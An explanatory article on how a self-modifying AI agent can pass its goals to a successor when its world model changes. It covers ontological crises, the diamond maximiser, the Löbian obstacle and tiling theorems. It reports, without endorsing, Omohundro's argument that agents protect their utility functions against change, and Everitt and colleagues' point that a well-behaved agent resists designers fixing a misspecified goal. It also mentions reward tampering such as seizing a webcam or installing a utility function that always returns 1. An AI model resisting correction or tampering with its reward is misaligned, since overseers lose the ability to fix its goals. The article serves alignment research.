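# Carrying goals into a successor or a modified self when the model of the world changes

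## How an agent's goals depend on its picture of the world

A system that designs a more capable replacement for itself, or rewrites its own program, has to pass on its goals along with its abilities. The new system may describe the world in different terms, and a goal written in the old terms may then mean something else, or nothing. Most of the work on this problem comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But the problem is older than computers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to royal succession and to the trouble organisations have keeping sight of their purpose.

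An agent is a person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose between actions, it needs a world model, an internal account of how the world is and how it responds to the agent's actions. Each world model has an ontology, the kinds of things, states and relations it uses to describe the world. A road map's ontology includes roads and junctions, while that of a geological map of the same valley includes strata and faults. Most formal work represents the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of this number, which is its average across outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent that designs another agent or rewrites itself is the predecessor, and the resulting agent is the successor, even when both are the same machine at different times.

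A utility function can score only what the world model describes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc 2018, first circulated in 2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers specified temperature through the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, the new model may not refer to atoms at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, in which the utility function uses terms that the new world model no longer contains. The agent cannot plan until it resolves the crisis.

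One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's percepts, the raw inputs it receives, because their format stays the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and percepts are only a proxy for them. For example, an agent whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds from its webcam can achieve it by taking control of the webcam.

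### Why an agent would want its successor to share its goals

The usual argument comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who held in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent ranks possible futures by its current utility function, and a future in which its successor works for something else will usually rank low. This reasoning does not assume any instinct for self-preservation. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. The agent has every reason to prevent this change, even though it would be content afterwards. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he extends the reasoning to helpers, arguing that an agent gains by creating proxies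 that promote its utility function. It will usually want to preserve itself too, because it can be more certain of its own commitment than of theirs.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. A utility function might reward changes to itself, or take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. An agent might also adopt a real desire to retaliate to make a threat credible, and one facing destruction might accept a partial change to its goals to survive.

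Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems and found two conditions on it. The agent must predict the future as its modified self would make it, and it must score that future by its current utility function. At time *t* such an agent values an action by the expected sum, over all later steps *k*, of

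γ^(k−t) × u_t(history up to step k),

where u_t is the utility function it holds at time *t*, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and the expectation covers futures in which the successors choose the actions. If the agent instead scores each step by whatever utility function it will hold by then, its best move is to install one that returns 1 for everything. Everitt and colleagues picture a chess program that finds a bug in its interface and does exactly this. If the agent ignores the effect of a rewrite on its later choices, it is indifferent between a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one.

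These theorems hold the agent's picture of the world still. Its rule for predicting percepts stays the same through every modification, and its utility functions take as input a record of actions and percepts. Copying the utility function is therefore enough to copy the goal. Once the successor may have a different world model, Omohundro's reason for wanting a successor with the same goal survives, but the agent has lost its test for recognising one. (The theorems on tiling, which concern when an agent has no motive to change its own properties in a successor, raise further questions of proof and trust.)

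### The diamond maximiser

The standard illustration comes from *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. The task is to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given a computer larger than physics allows. Yudkowsky chose diamond because, unlike a good life, it has a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If even this goal is hard to load into an agent, the complexity of human values cannot be the only reason that loading goals is hard.

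Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* pairs the goal with a toy world model. The model stores each atom as a token with a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four 6s. Atoms have no parts in this model.

This agent might build a successor that models the world in terms of nuclei and electrons. In the successor's model, a diamond is an arrangement of six-proton nuclei with electrons shared between them. If the predecessor copies its utility function over unchanged, the function searches the new model for tokens of type 6, finds none, and returns zero. It returns zero for a universe full of diamond and for one without any, so the successor has no reason to prefer either.

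The successor behaves more strangely if it keeps a little doubt about the new physics. Suppose it gives 99.9% probability to nuclear physics and 0.1% to the old theory, on which atoms are basic. It can choose between a plan that fills a galaxy with diamond only if nuclear physics is right, and one that makes a single gram only if atoms are basic. Each plan achieves nothing otherwise. The copied utility function doesn't count diamond made of nuclei, so the first plan has an expected score of zero and the second a thousandth of a gram, and the successor chooses the second. As Arbital observes, an agent whose utility function is constant over some class of worlds behaves as if it refused to believe in those worlds.

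The predecessor could try to prevent this by forbidding its successor any model without basic atoms. The same article examines this idea using a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, but the variant may consider only universes of classical atoms. When it receives evidence from quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulator. It is not obvious what that would lead it to do in our universe.

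A person who loved diamonds would simply decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats a general formula for it as an open problem. Rebinding is hard partly because it requires choices that never came up under the old goal. For example, a successor that knows about neutrons must decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14, because it allows six protons and any number of neutrons, but a designer who knew only about atoms could not have written that clause. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental parts of a person and lack others.

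A commenter on the article objects that the whole difficulty comes from the toy goal. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into a particular model, which nobody would try with a realistic goal. The commenter would rather have the agent learn what a word refers to and revise that belief as its physics changes. This is a fair complaint against hand-written utility functions. But a predecessor that followed the advice would still have to hand on the learning mechanism, and would need some assurance that the mechanism would keep finding the same things in the successor's model.

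### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

The diamond story combines two problems that Arbital treats separately. With an unknown substrate, the designers do not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can say that carbon has six protons and that protons consist of quarks, but quarks may turn out to have parts too. With an unknown representation, the designers may know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find one in the agent's model. AIXI is an extreme case of the second problem because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs. An outsider can interpret a program's output, which is a prediction of webcam data, but the program might contain a model of the world accurate to the last atom in a format the outsider does not know how to read.

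Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, concluded that if an agent learns its own model, its utility function must begin as a set of specifications, to be matched later to structures in that model. The general problem of making a goal refer to the same things in the world, however the agent comes to represent them, is called ontology identification. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the two gaps compound each other. Finding atoms inside a program that computes quantum physics is harder than finding them inside one that computes atomic physics, since the quantum program may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom.

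A more efficient representation is likely to cause trouble before new physics does. No real agent has enough computing power to model the world atom by atom. It will think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry, and it has a reason to change any of these descriptions whenever it finds one that takes less computation. A successor might agree with its predecessor about every law of physics but store each crystal as a single record giving the lattice type, the dimensions and the defects. The model would then contain no individual atoms for the old function to count, so the function would again return zero.

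According to Arbital, computational changes of this sort should come much earlier than physical ones. This prediction is based on incentives and nobody has measured it, but the incentive is strong. Omohundro notes that an efficiency gain takes resources once and then benefits the system for as long as it runs.

Human experience gives some reason to think that goals can survive a change in an agent's theory of what the world is made of, but much less reason to think they can survive a change in the concepts it uses to represent the world. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like chairs and friends, and that this is why human values can survive upheavals in fundamental physics. A diamond maximiser whose goal was defined in terms of sparkly, hard stuff might likewise keep its goal after discovering the atomic nucleus.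 But an agent may well reorganise its high-level categories to become more efficient, and Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values in that case.

### Learning, rewriting and building

An agent's goals can pass to a new world model in three ways: the agent learns, it rewrites its own code, or it builds a separate system to act for it. Demski and Garrabrant group all three under robust delegation and see no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same. An agent that is part of its environment has no privileged link to its future self, which is just another part of that environment. This seems logically right, but in practice the three cases differ in when the agent has to settle on the new representation and in who is around afterwards to notice a mistake.

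Learning is the easiest case, because new concepts can arrive a few at a time while the old ones are still in use. An agent that begins to suspect that nuclei exist can check that "carbon atom" and "nucleus with six protons" refer to the same matter, and restate its goal in the new terms once it is satisfied. It may do this badly (the agent confined to classical atoms never manages it), but it has the evidence and the old goal at the same time.

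An agent that rewrites its code must choose the new representation, and specify how its goal applies to it, before the new code has run. If it instead installs a program that learns its own representation, it must write a goal for a model that does not exist yet. This puts it in the same position as the human programmers in Arbital's example, who must identify diamonds in a representation they cannot read. Once the new code takes over, the old evaluator is gone unless the agent kept a copy.

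An agent that builds a separate successor must make the same choice in advance. It must also put its goal into another mind from scratch. Demski and Garrabrant remark that this raises the problem of loading values more directly than delegating to one's future self does. The predecessor may survive to watch the result, but the successor is supposed to be more capable and may reason in terms the predecessor cannot follow, which would limit how much watching helps.

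The successor also has Omohundro's reason for protecting its goals, and it will protect the goals it actually received. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of their well-behaved agent, which will resist if its designers specified the initial utility function wrongly and later want to change it. By the same reasoning, a successor whose utility function counts only carbon-12, because its predecessor did not know of any other kind, would resist an amendment to include carbon-14.

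## What proofs about self-modifying agents assume

An agent can want its successor to keep its goal but have no way to check that it will. Several researchers have tried to prove when an agent has good grounds to approve what it is about to become. Many of them have had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Some of their theorems concern agents that reason by formal proof, and others concern agents that estimate expected utility. All of the theorems assume that the predecessor and the successor describe the world in the same terms. They can therefore cover a successor that applies a new decision rule to the old world model, but not one whose new model describes nuclei instead of atoms.

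### Reflective stability, tiling and trust

An agent's design is reflectively stable if the agent, on examining it, would choose to keep it. Some designs fail this test for reasons unrelated to their goals. The usual example is causal decision theory, which picks the action with the best causal consequences. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a larger sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer affect what is in them, and it usually finds the closed box empty. If it could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would become an agent that takes only the closed box. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, regard a decision theory that recommends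 its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent.

One way to make stability precise is to divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which is the agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent may be content with its successor only because the list contains nothing better. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, so that the properties repeat through time like tiles across a floor.

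A desirable property rarely tiles alone. For example, a safeguard against harming people lasts only if the agent's decision procedure gives it no reason to remove the safeguard, and that procedure has to last too. Researchers therefore usually try to show that a whole abstract design tiles. They can leave out details such as the hardware, provided it runs the software faithfully.

The same definition of trust applies between separate agents. A human deciding whether to rely on an AI system faces a version of the alignment problem. An AI system that trusts humans in this sense does not want to interfere when they modify it or shut it down, which is a central part of corrigibility. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help with both cases, but say that the theorems are still far from yielding practical advice. Part of the remaining work is the subject of this section,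 because people and AI systems may well have different world models.

### The Vingean principle

Under the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent must base its trust in a more capable successor on abstract reasoning about that successor rather than on a forecast of its particular actions. An agent that could predict all of the successor's choices would already be as capable, so it cannot check the successor by working out what it will do and scoring the results.

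An online encyclopaedia entry, *Vingean reflection*, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they could conclude that it was trying to win and using an effective method.

Formally, the principle restricts how the predecessor may reason about its successor's actions. It must reason about all actions at once: for every action *b*, if the successor takes *b*, then *b* achieves the goal. It may not reason that the successor will take a particular action, such as action 17, and that this action is good.

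Deep Blue's programmers had the advantage of describing chess in the same way the program did. A win was a position with the opposing king in checkmate, and the programmers knew how the program stored positions. If the program had developed a representation without pieces or squares, they would have needed a separate argument to show that its goal was to win.

### Agents that act on proofs

Work on tiling began with agents that act only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Suppose that the agent uses a formal proof system *T*, and that its goal is a sentence *G*, such as "at least a tonne of diamond will exist". It takes an action *b* only if it has found a proof in *T* of

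*b* → *G* ("if I do *b*, then *G*").

One action available to the agent is to build a successor that uses the same rule, *T* and *G*. To approve this action, the agent has to prove that it will lead to *G*.

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it finds a proof in *T* of *b* → *G*. The predecessor can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. So, whatever action *b* the successor takes, *T* proves *b* → *G*.
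3. So *b* → *G* is true, and when the successor does *b*, *G* will follow.

This argument satisfies the Vingean principle because it never mentions a particular action. The problem is the move from step 2 to step 3, which needs the premise that if *T* proves *b* → *G*, then *b* → *G* is true. Because the agent acts only on proofs in *T*, *T* itself must prove this premise for every action *b*, even though an agent that relies on *T* would seem to accept it already.

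Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows why it cannot. Write □φ for the statement "*T* proves φ". For any proof system *T* that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

In other words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. The proof uses Kurt Gödel's techniques to construct a self-referential sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".

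1. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves the equivalent statement □ψ → φ. *T* can check its own proofs, so it proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives a proof in *T* of □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
4. *T* can check this proof, so it proves □ψ.
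5. Steps 2 and 4 together give a proof of φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

With *b* → *G* in place of φ, if *T* proved the premise that the predecessor needs for every action, it would also prove *b* → *G* for every action, including that burning every diamond leads to a tonne of diamond. Every action would then count as a proven way to reach the agent's goal, so its rule would no longer guide it. A proof system that separates good actions from bad ones therefore cannot prove the premise, and the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* explains the same difficulty in everyday terms, saying that an agent cannot formally believe that whatever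 it believes is true.

The agent can still approve a successor with a weaker proof system. If *T₂* consists of *T₁* plus the axiom that whatever *T₁* proves is true, an agent that uses *T₂* can approve one that uses *T₁*. But each generation then has a weaker proof system than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) discussed the same difficulty in *Vingean Reflection*, a survey of proof-based agents. They did not expect real systems to run entirely on formal proofs, but thought proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor.

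Amin has a more practical aim in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), which proposes requiring self-modifying programs to attach a proof to each modification, so that engineers can establish properties of the whole system even though its code changes. If the part that checks the proofs never changes, the system does not need to prove its own reasoning sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The engineers must still state the property in terms that apply both before and after the change.

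Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents need something similar. The LessWrong wiki entry *tiling agents* describes the agents as deriving trust "assuming that all agents will share the same axioms". Suppose instead that the diamond maximiser's system *T* describes atoms and its successor's system *T′* describes nuclei. The successor acts on proofs of *b* → *G′*, where *G′* is a sentence about six-proton nuclei. Even if the predecessor found a way round Löb's theorem and could accept everything that *T′* proves, it would learn only that its successor will bring about *G′*. It wants *G*, so it also needs a proof that *G′* implies *G*. *T* has no terms for nuclei and so cannot state that implication, a problem that does not arise when both agents start with the same *G*.

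### Agents that maximise expected utility

Löb's theorem applies to proofs, so one way to avoid it is to study agents that do not rely on them. Everitt and colleagues did this with idealised agents that maximise expected utility. They call an agent realistic if it meets the previous section's two conditions on how it predicts and scores the future.

In this model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other names the policy that the agent will follow from the next step on. A policy is a rule that turns the history so far into an action. In a second version of the model, the agent names a utility function instead. The agent can install any policy or utility function that has a name, at any time. The model deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when it can make any change will also refrain when it has fewer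 options.

The agent also has a belief ρ, which gives the probability of each possible percept after any history. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither ρ nor the utility functions depend on the record of past modifications, so the designers cannot build in a penalty for self-modification. The theorem holds without such a penalty, which might also discourage useful changes such as faster code.

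The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will choose actions just as good as the initial policy would have chosen, as judged by the initial utility function. To prove this, suppose that the agent's current policy is choosing optimally, and that one of the policies it could install next would act badly after some percept. The belief ρ gives every percept a probability above zero, so installing the bad policy has lower expected utility than keeping the initial one, and an agent that chooses optimally will not install it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies at each later step.

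Everitt and colleagues improve on an earlier result by Hibbard, who showed that an agent would leave its utility function alone if it could modify itself only for a strict gain. They let the agent break ties in any way and still rule out harmful changes. They also call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because they define performance by the same quantity that the agent maximises. The guarantee covers only histories that occur, so a policy the agent installs may act badly in situations it should never reach. The chess program from the previous section would leave its utility function alone, but the theorem does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program that supplies its percepts.

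The common ontology comes from ρ and the set of percepts, which stay fixed even when the agent installs a new utility function. A new policy allows more freedom, because a policy is only a rule for choosing actions, and the program that carries it out could contain a completely different world model. The predecessor would judge the policy by its behaviour, so it would not have to understand that model. This seems to remove the need for a common ontology, but it has two drawbacks.

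The first assumption is that the predecessor knows what its successor would do after every possible history. The Vingean principle rules out this knowledge when the successor is more capable. The second is that the predecessor scores the successor's behaviour with its own ρ and utility function. Its initial policy is already optimal by that measure, so a successor with a more accurate world model can at most match its score. The theorem therefore describes an agent that expects no gain from a better world model, but the problem of carrying goals into a successor arises because an agent does expect such a gain.

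Everitt and colleagues also mention that if learning works by replacing the initial utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into an agent that does not learn. A diamond maximiser told to install a new utility function after discovering the nucleus would have the same preference, because the new function would be a mistake by the standard of its current one. Its designers would have to write the revision into the original utility function, so that the agent regarded it as part of its goal from the start.

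### Theorem 1 of *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues wanted tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility but do not foresee their own actions. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not derive a positive result from it. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as mathematical sketches.

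The agent has a set *O* of possible observations and, for each observation, a set of possible actions. An observation includes anything the agent remembers. A policy π assigns an action to every observation, and each pair of an observation and an action is a policy-point. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they overwrite certain policy-points. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot that can solder its own circuits can also pretend to solder them.

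Any policy π can be turned into an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Suppose a robot would normally go on patrol in the evening, but its policy is to rewire itself in the morning so that it will recharge instead. Its effective policy is to pretend to rewire itself in the morning and then recharge in the evening.

The agent chooses according to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. For example, suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it has nothing to gain by paying. An updateless agent pays anyway, because before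 the flip a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, while a policy of refusing is worth $0.

The version called UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once:

π\* = the policy π with the highest E_p(*u* | I follow π),

where *p* is the agent's prior (its probabilities before any observation), *u* is its utility and E_p is the expected value according to *p*. The theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without something of this kind the world could simply punish agents for leaving themselves alone, and no tiling theorem would be possible.

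Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). To prove this, let π_m be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy eff(π_m) contains no self-modifying actions, so eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m). Since π_m and eff(π_m) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good one that does not.

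Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, leaving no later decision-maker for the earlier one to trust. They add that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, since real agents have to think through new situations as they meet them.

### Theorem 3 and its assumptions

Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, comes closer to this because it decides on one action at a time. When it observes *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest

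E_p(*u* | I do *a* on observing *o*),

and it may be uncertain about how it will act after other observations. As a result it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that an agent must choose twice between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. An agent with this weakness has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

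Theorem 2 excludes them by assuming that any policy at least as good overall as the agent's own also looks at least as good at every decision. Demski and colleagues reject their own assumption as "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. Theorem 3 replaces it with five narrower assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one policy-point, which cannot be its own, and the action it puts there is not self-modifying.
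- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying a later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it when the later choice would have been the same anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best possible pair of actions for two decisions. The agent expects to do at least as well if it knows only that its second action will belong to that best pair as it would if it knew which action that was. (The argmax of a function is the input that gives it its highest value.)
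- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the best action for the second decision, taken alone, is also the best one in combination with a good, non-modifying action at the first.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that will be.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action (Theorem 3). By Fine-Grained Fairness, an action that would force a certain later choice is worth the same as pretending to modify while the later choice happens anyway. That combination is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it takes the best non-modifying action now and knows only that its later choice will come from that pair. Action Coordination lets it replace that later choice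 with whatever UDT 1.0 recommends at the time. The agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so this adds no information. The resulting value is therefore that of its best non-modifying action, and the self-modification can be worth no more.

This satisfies the Vingean principle in one respect, because the agent trusts its later choice without knowing what it will be. But Demski and colleagues point out that Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to know how valuable that choice will be, or else to overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The criticism is serious for a more capable successor, which is hard to evaluate largely because its predecessor cannot tell how good the options it finds will be.

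Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe. The Limited Self-Modification assumption allows an agent to change its response to only one observation, but a successor that replaces its world model would change its response to a great many. They expect that they can relax this assumption considerably but not remove it, at least for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it will not have seen all the consequences.

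*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript on a personal website, weakens Faith in Joint Argmax. It allows the agent to fall short of the best value by up to ε and derives that a self-modifying action can then look better by at most ε. Under further assumptions about learning, the average shortfall tends to zero over time. If this is correct, the agent still has to learn the value of its future choices but doesn't have to know it from the start.

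### One prior, one utility, one set of observations

In *Understanding Trust*, the same *p*, *u* and *O* serve both the agent that trusts and the agent that it trusts. The proof of Theorem 3 shows this most clearly. At one point the predecessor evaluates its own action *a* on the supposition that its successor will choose well:

E_p(*u* | I do *a* now, and later I do the *a′* with the highest E_p(*u* | I do *a′* later)).

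The outer expectation is the predecessor's assessment, and the inner one is the predecessor's description of how the successor will decide. Both contain the same *p* and *u*.

For the diamond maximiser, *p* assigns probabilities to arrangements of atoms and *u* counts the carbon atoms bonded to four others. A successor that thinks in terms of nuclei has a different distribution, *p′*, over arrangements of nuclei, and the inner expectation has to use it. If the old *u* is kept there, the expectation is undefined or, as in Arbital's toy program, *u* returns zero for every world. Writing *u′* instead would only name the function the predecessor has to find. Until the predecessor has a *u′* and some reason to think that *u′* and *u* favour the same things, it cannot even state Faith in Joint Argmax or Action Coordination for this successor.

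The theorems therefore show that a goal can persist from one mind to the other when both can already express it, but not how the second mind became able to express it. Demski's project description *seeking collaborators* defines tiling with the same limit, saying that a set of properties tiles if it guarantees its own preservation "when present in both predecessor and successor". Safe self-improvement may or may not require a solution to ontology identification, since an agent might find another way to make its goal expressible in the successor, or never face the problem.

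Updateless agents depend on the assumption more heavily than most. They judge every decision by their original prior, and an observation only determines which entry of the policy applies. If the prior gave no probability to worlds made of nuclei, no experiment will lead the agent to consider them. Demski and colleagues sketch a more realistic agent based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with more time to think. The agent assigns probabilities to more statements as it thinks, but they all belong to one formal language fixed at the start, so it gains no new concepts.

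*Tiling Without Omniscience* has the same limit and lists it as an open question. Its results assume that the predecessor and the successor share a single logical inductor, the program that assigns the probabilities. If the successor had its own inductor, there would be two sets of probabilities to compare, and the paper acknowledges that a central lemma would need rewriting. The lemma would need rewriting even if both inductors dealt with the same statements, and they might not if the successor had a new ontology.

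## The argument that safe self-improvement requires ontology identification

The theorems on self-modification apply only when predecessor and successor share an ontology. One could conclude from this that no agent can improve itself safely until someone solves ontology identification. The strongest argument for this conclusion has five premises.

1. A predecessor judges possible successors by its current utility function.
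2. That function scores only outcomes described in the predecessor's own ontology.
3. A much more capable successor will use a different ontology, and its goal will be in those new terms.
4. The predecessor cannot foresee what such a successor will do, so it has to judge the successor by its goal.
5. The predecessor cannot score a goal in the new terms unless something links them to the old ones.

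Without a link, the predecessor cannot tell a successor that shares its goal from one that does not. Ontology identification is the problem of finding that link, so an agent that improves itself before solving it can only guess whether its successor will share its goal.

If an agent has a utility function, the first two premises are hard to dispute. Everitt and colleagues' theorems depend on premise 1, and premise 2 follows from the definition of a utility function. Premise 3 is a prediction based mainly on the incentive to find more efficient ways of representing the world.

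Premise 4 matters more than it may seem to, because a predecessor can test its successor only in situations that it can set up and inspect, and it wants a more capable successor largely for other situations. In small trials, the predecessor could count the results in its own terms without understanding the successor's model, just as someone who knows no nuclear physics can hire a physicist to make diamonds and then count the stones. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point with a military example. Existing methods of program verification might ensure that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but checking an artificial general running a whole war is a different problem, because a general has far more room to invent strategies.

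### What MIRI's researchers claim

The premises draw on work by MIRI's researchers, but that work does not reach the conclusion. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. One covers Vingean reflection, meaning reliable reasoning about smarter successors, and a separate one covers realistic world models, the topic that includes ontology identification.

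Soares and Fallenstein write in the agenda that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its impact "depends entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about those modifications. They also say that researchers need to understand ontology identification better to fully specify the problem an agent faces when it pursues human goals in the real world. They do not say that an agent must solve ontology identification before it can reason correctly about modifying itself.

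Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. Its programmers inspect its first world model and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. If the system later adopts a model based on nuclear physics, this tool may fail as the diamond maximiser's utility function did, leaving the labels with nothing to refer to. Soares concludes that the system needs a method for finding what its labels refer to that still works when the world model changes. This requirement applies to any learning system whose world model changes, whether or not it rewrites itself.

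Arbital comes closest to making the full argument. According to *Ontology identification*, a tutorial that accompanies its main article, programmers could avoid the problem only with agents that hardly modify themselves or whose goals concern only sense data. The main article's list of possible research includes a proof that a goal able to identify its own objects in a changing model "can tile" wherever an ordinary utility function can. Arbital presents this as something to aim for and does not claim that self-improvement is unsafe without it.

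### Two kinds of carbon

The diamond maximiser shows what can go wrong without a link. Suppose that its old model has one kind of carbon and that its utility is the number of units of diamond. The new model separates carbon-12 from carbon-14. On a broad reading of the old goal both isotopes count, and on a narrow reading only carbon-12 does. In nature about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so the two readings agree almost exactly about every diamond the agent has come across. (Carbon-13, about one atom in a hundred, is left out here for simplicity.)

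The successor can choose between two plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Units of carbon-12 diamond | 100 | 30 |
| Units of carbon-14 diamond | 0 | 90 |
| Score if both isotopes count | 100 | 120 |
| Score if only carbon-12 counts | 100 | 30 |

A successor with the broad reading will choose plan B, and one with the narrow reading will choose plan A. If the predecessor gives the broad reading probability *q*, plan B has an expected score of

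120*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 90*q*,

while plan A scores 100 either way. Plan B is better only if *q* is greater than 7/9, or about 0.78. An agent that was 75% sure of the broad reading should still choose plan A.

A powerful agent is likely to produce unusual cases, so Plan B is less contrived than it may look, even though nobody has ever seen a diamond made mostly of carbon-14. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system will often push variables its objective ignores to extreme values. On the broad reading, the isotope is such a variable, so the successor would make a great deal of carbon-14 diamond if it were slightly easier to make.

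The agent cannot determine *q* by experiment. It could learn everything about both isotopes and still not know which of them its old goal referred to, because the old model never distinguished them. If the predecessor instead gave each unit of carbon-14 diamond a fixed weight *w* between 0 and 1, Plan B would score 30 + 90*w*, and the threshold would again be 7/9. For this choice, setting *q* amounts to deciding how much carbon-14 is worth, which supports Arbital's view that rebinding a goal involves a judgement of value. The calculation also assumes that a unit of diamond is worth the same on both readings. If units counted double on the narrow reading, the threshold would rise to 7/8.

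The old function ignores neutrons, so applying it unchanged would score plan B at 120. This is the simplest translation, and it may be the right one. But the old concept of carbon combined several properties that the agent had always found together. A carbon atom formed four bonds, had a certain weight and lasted indefinitely. Carbon-14 also forms four bonds, but it is heavier, and half of any quantity of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old goal gives no reason to treat the bonds as the property that matters.

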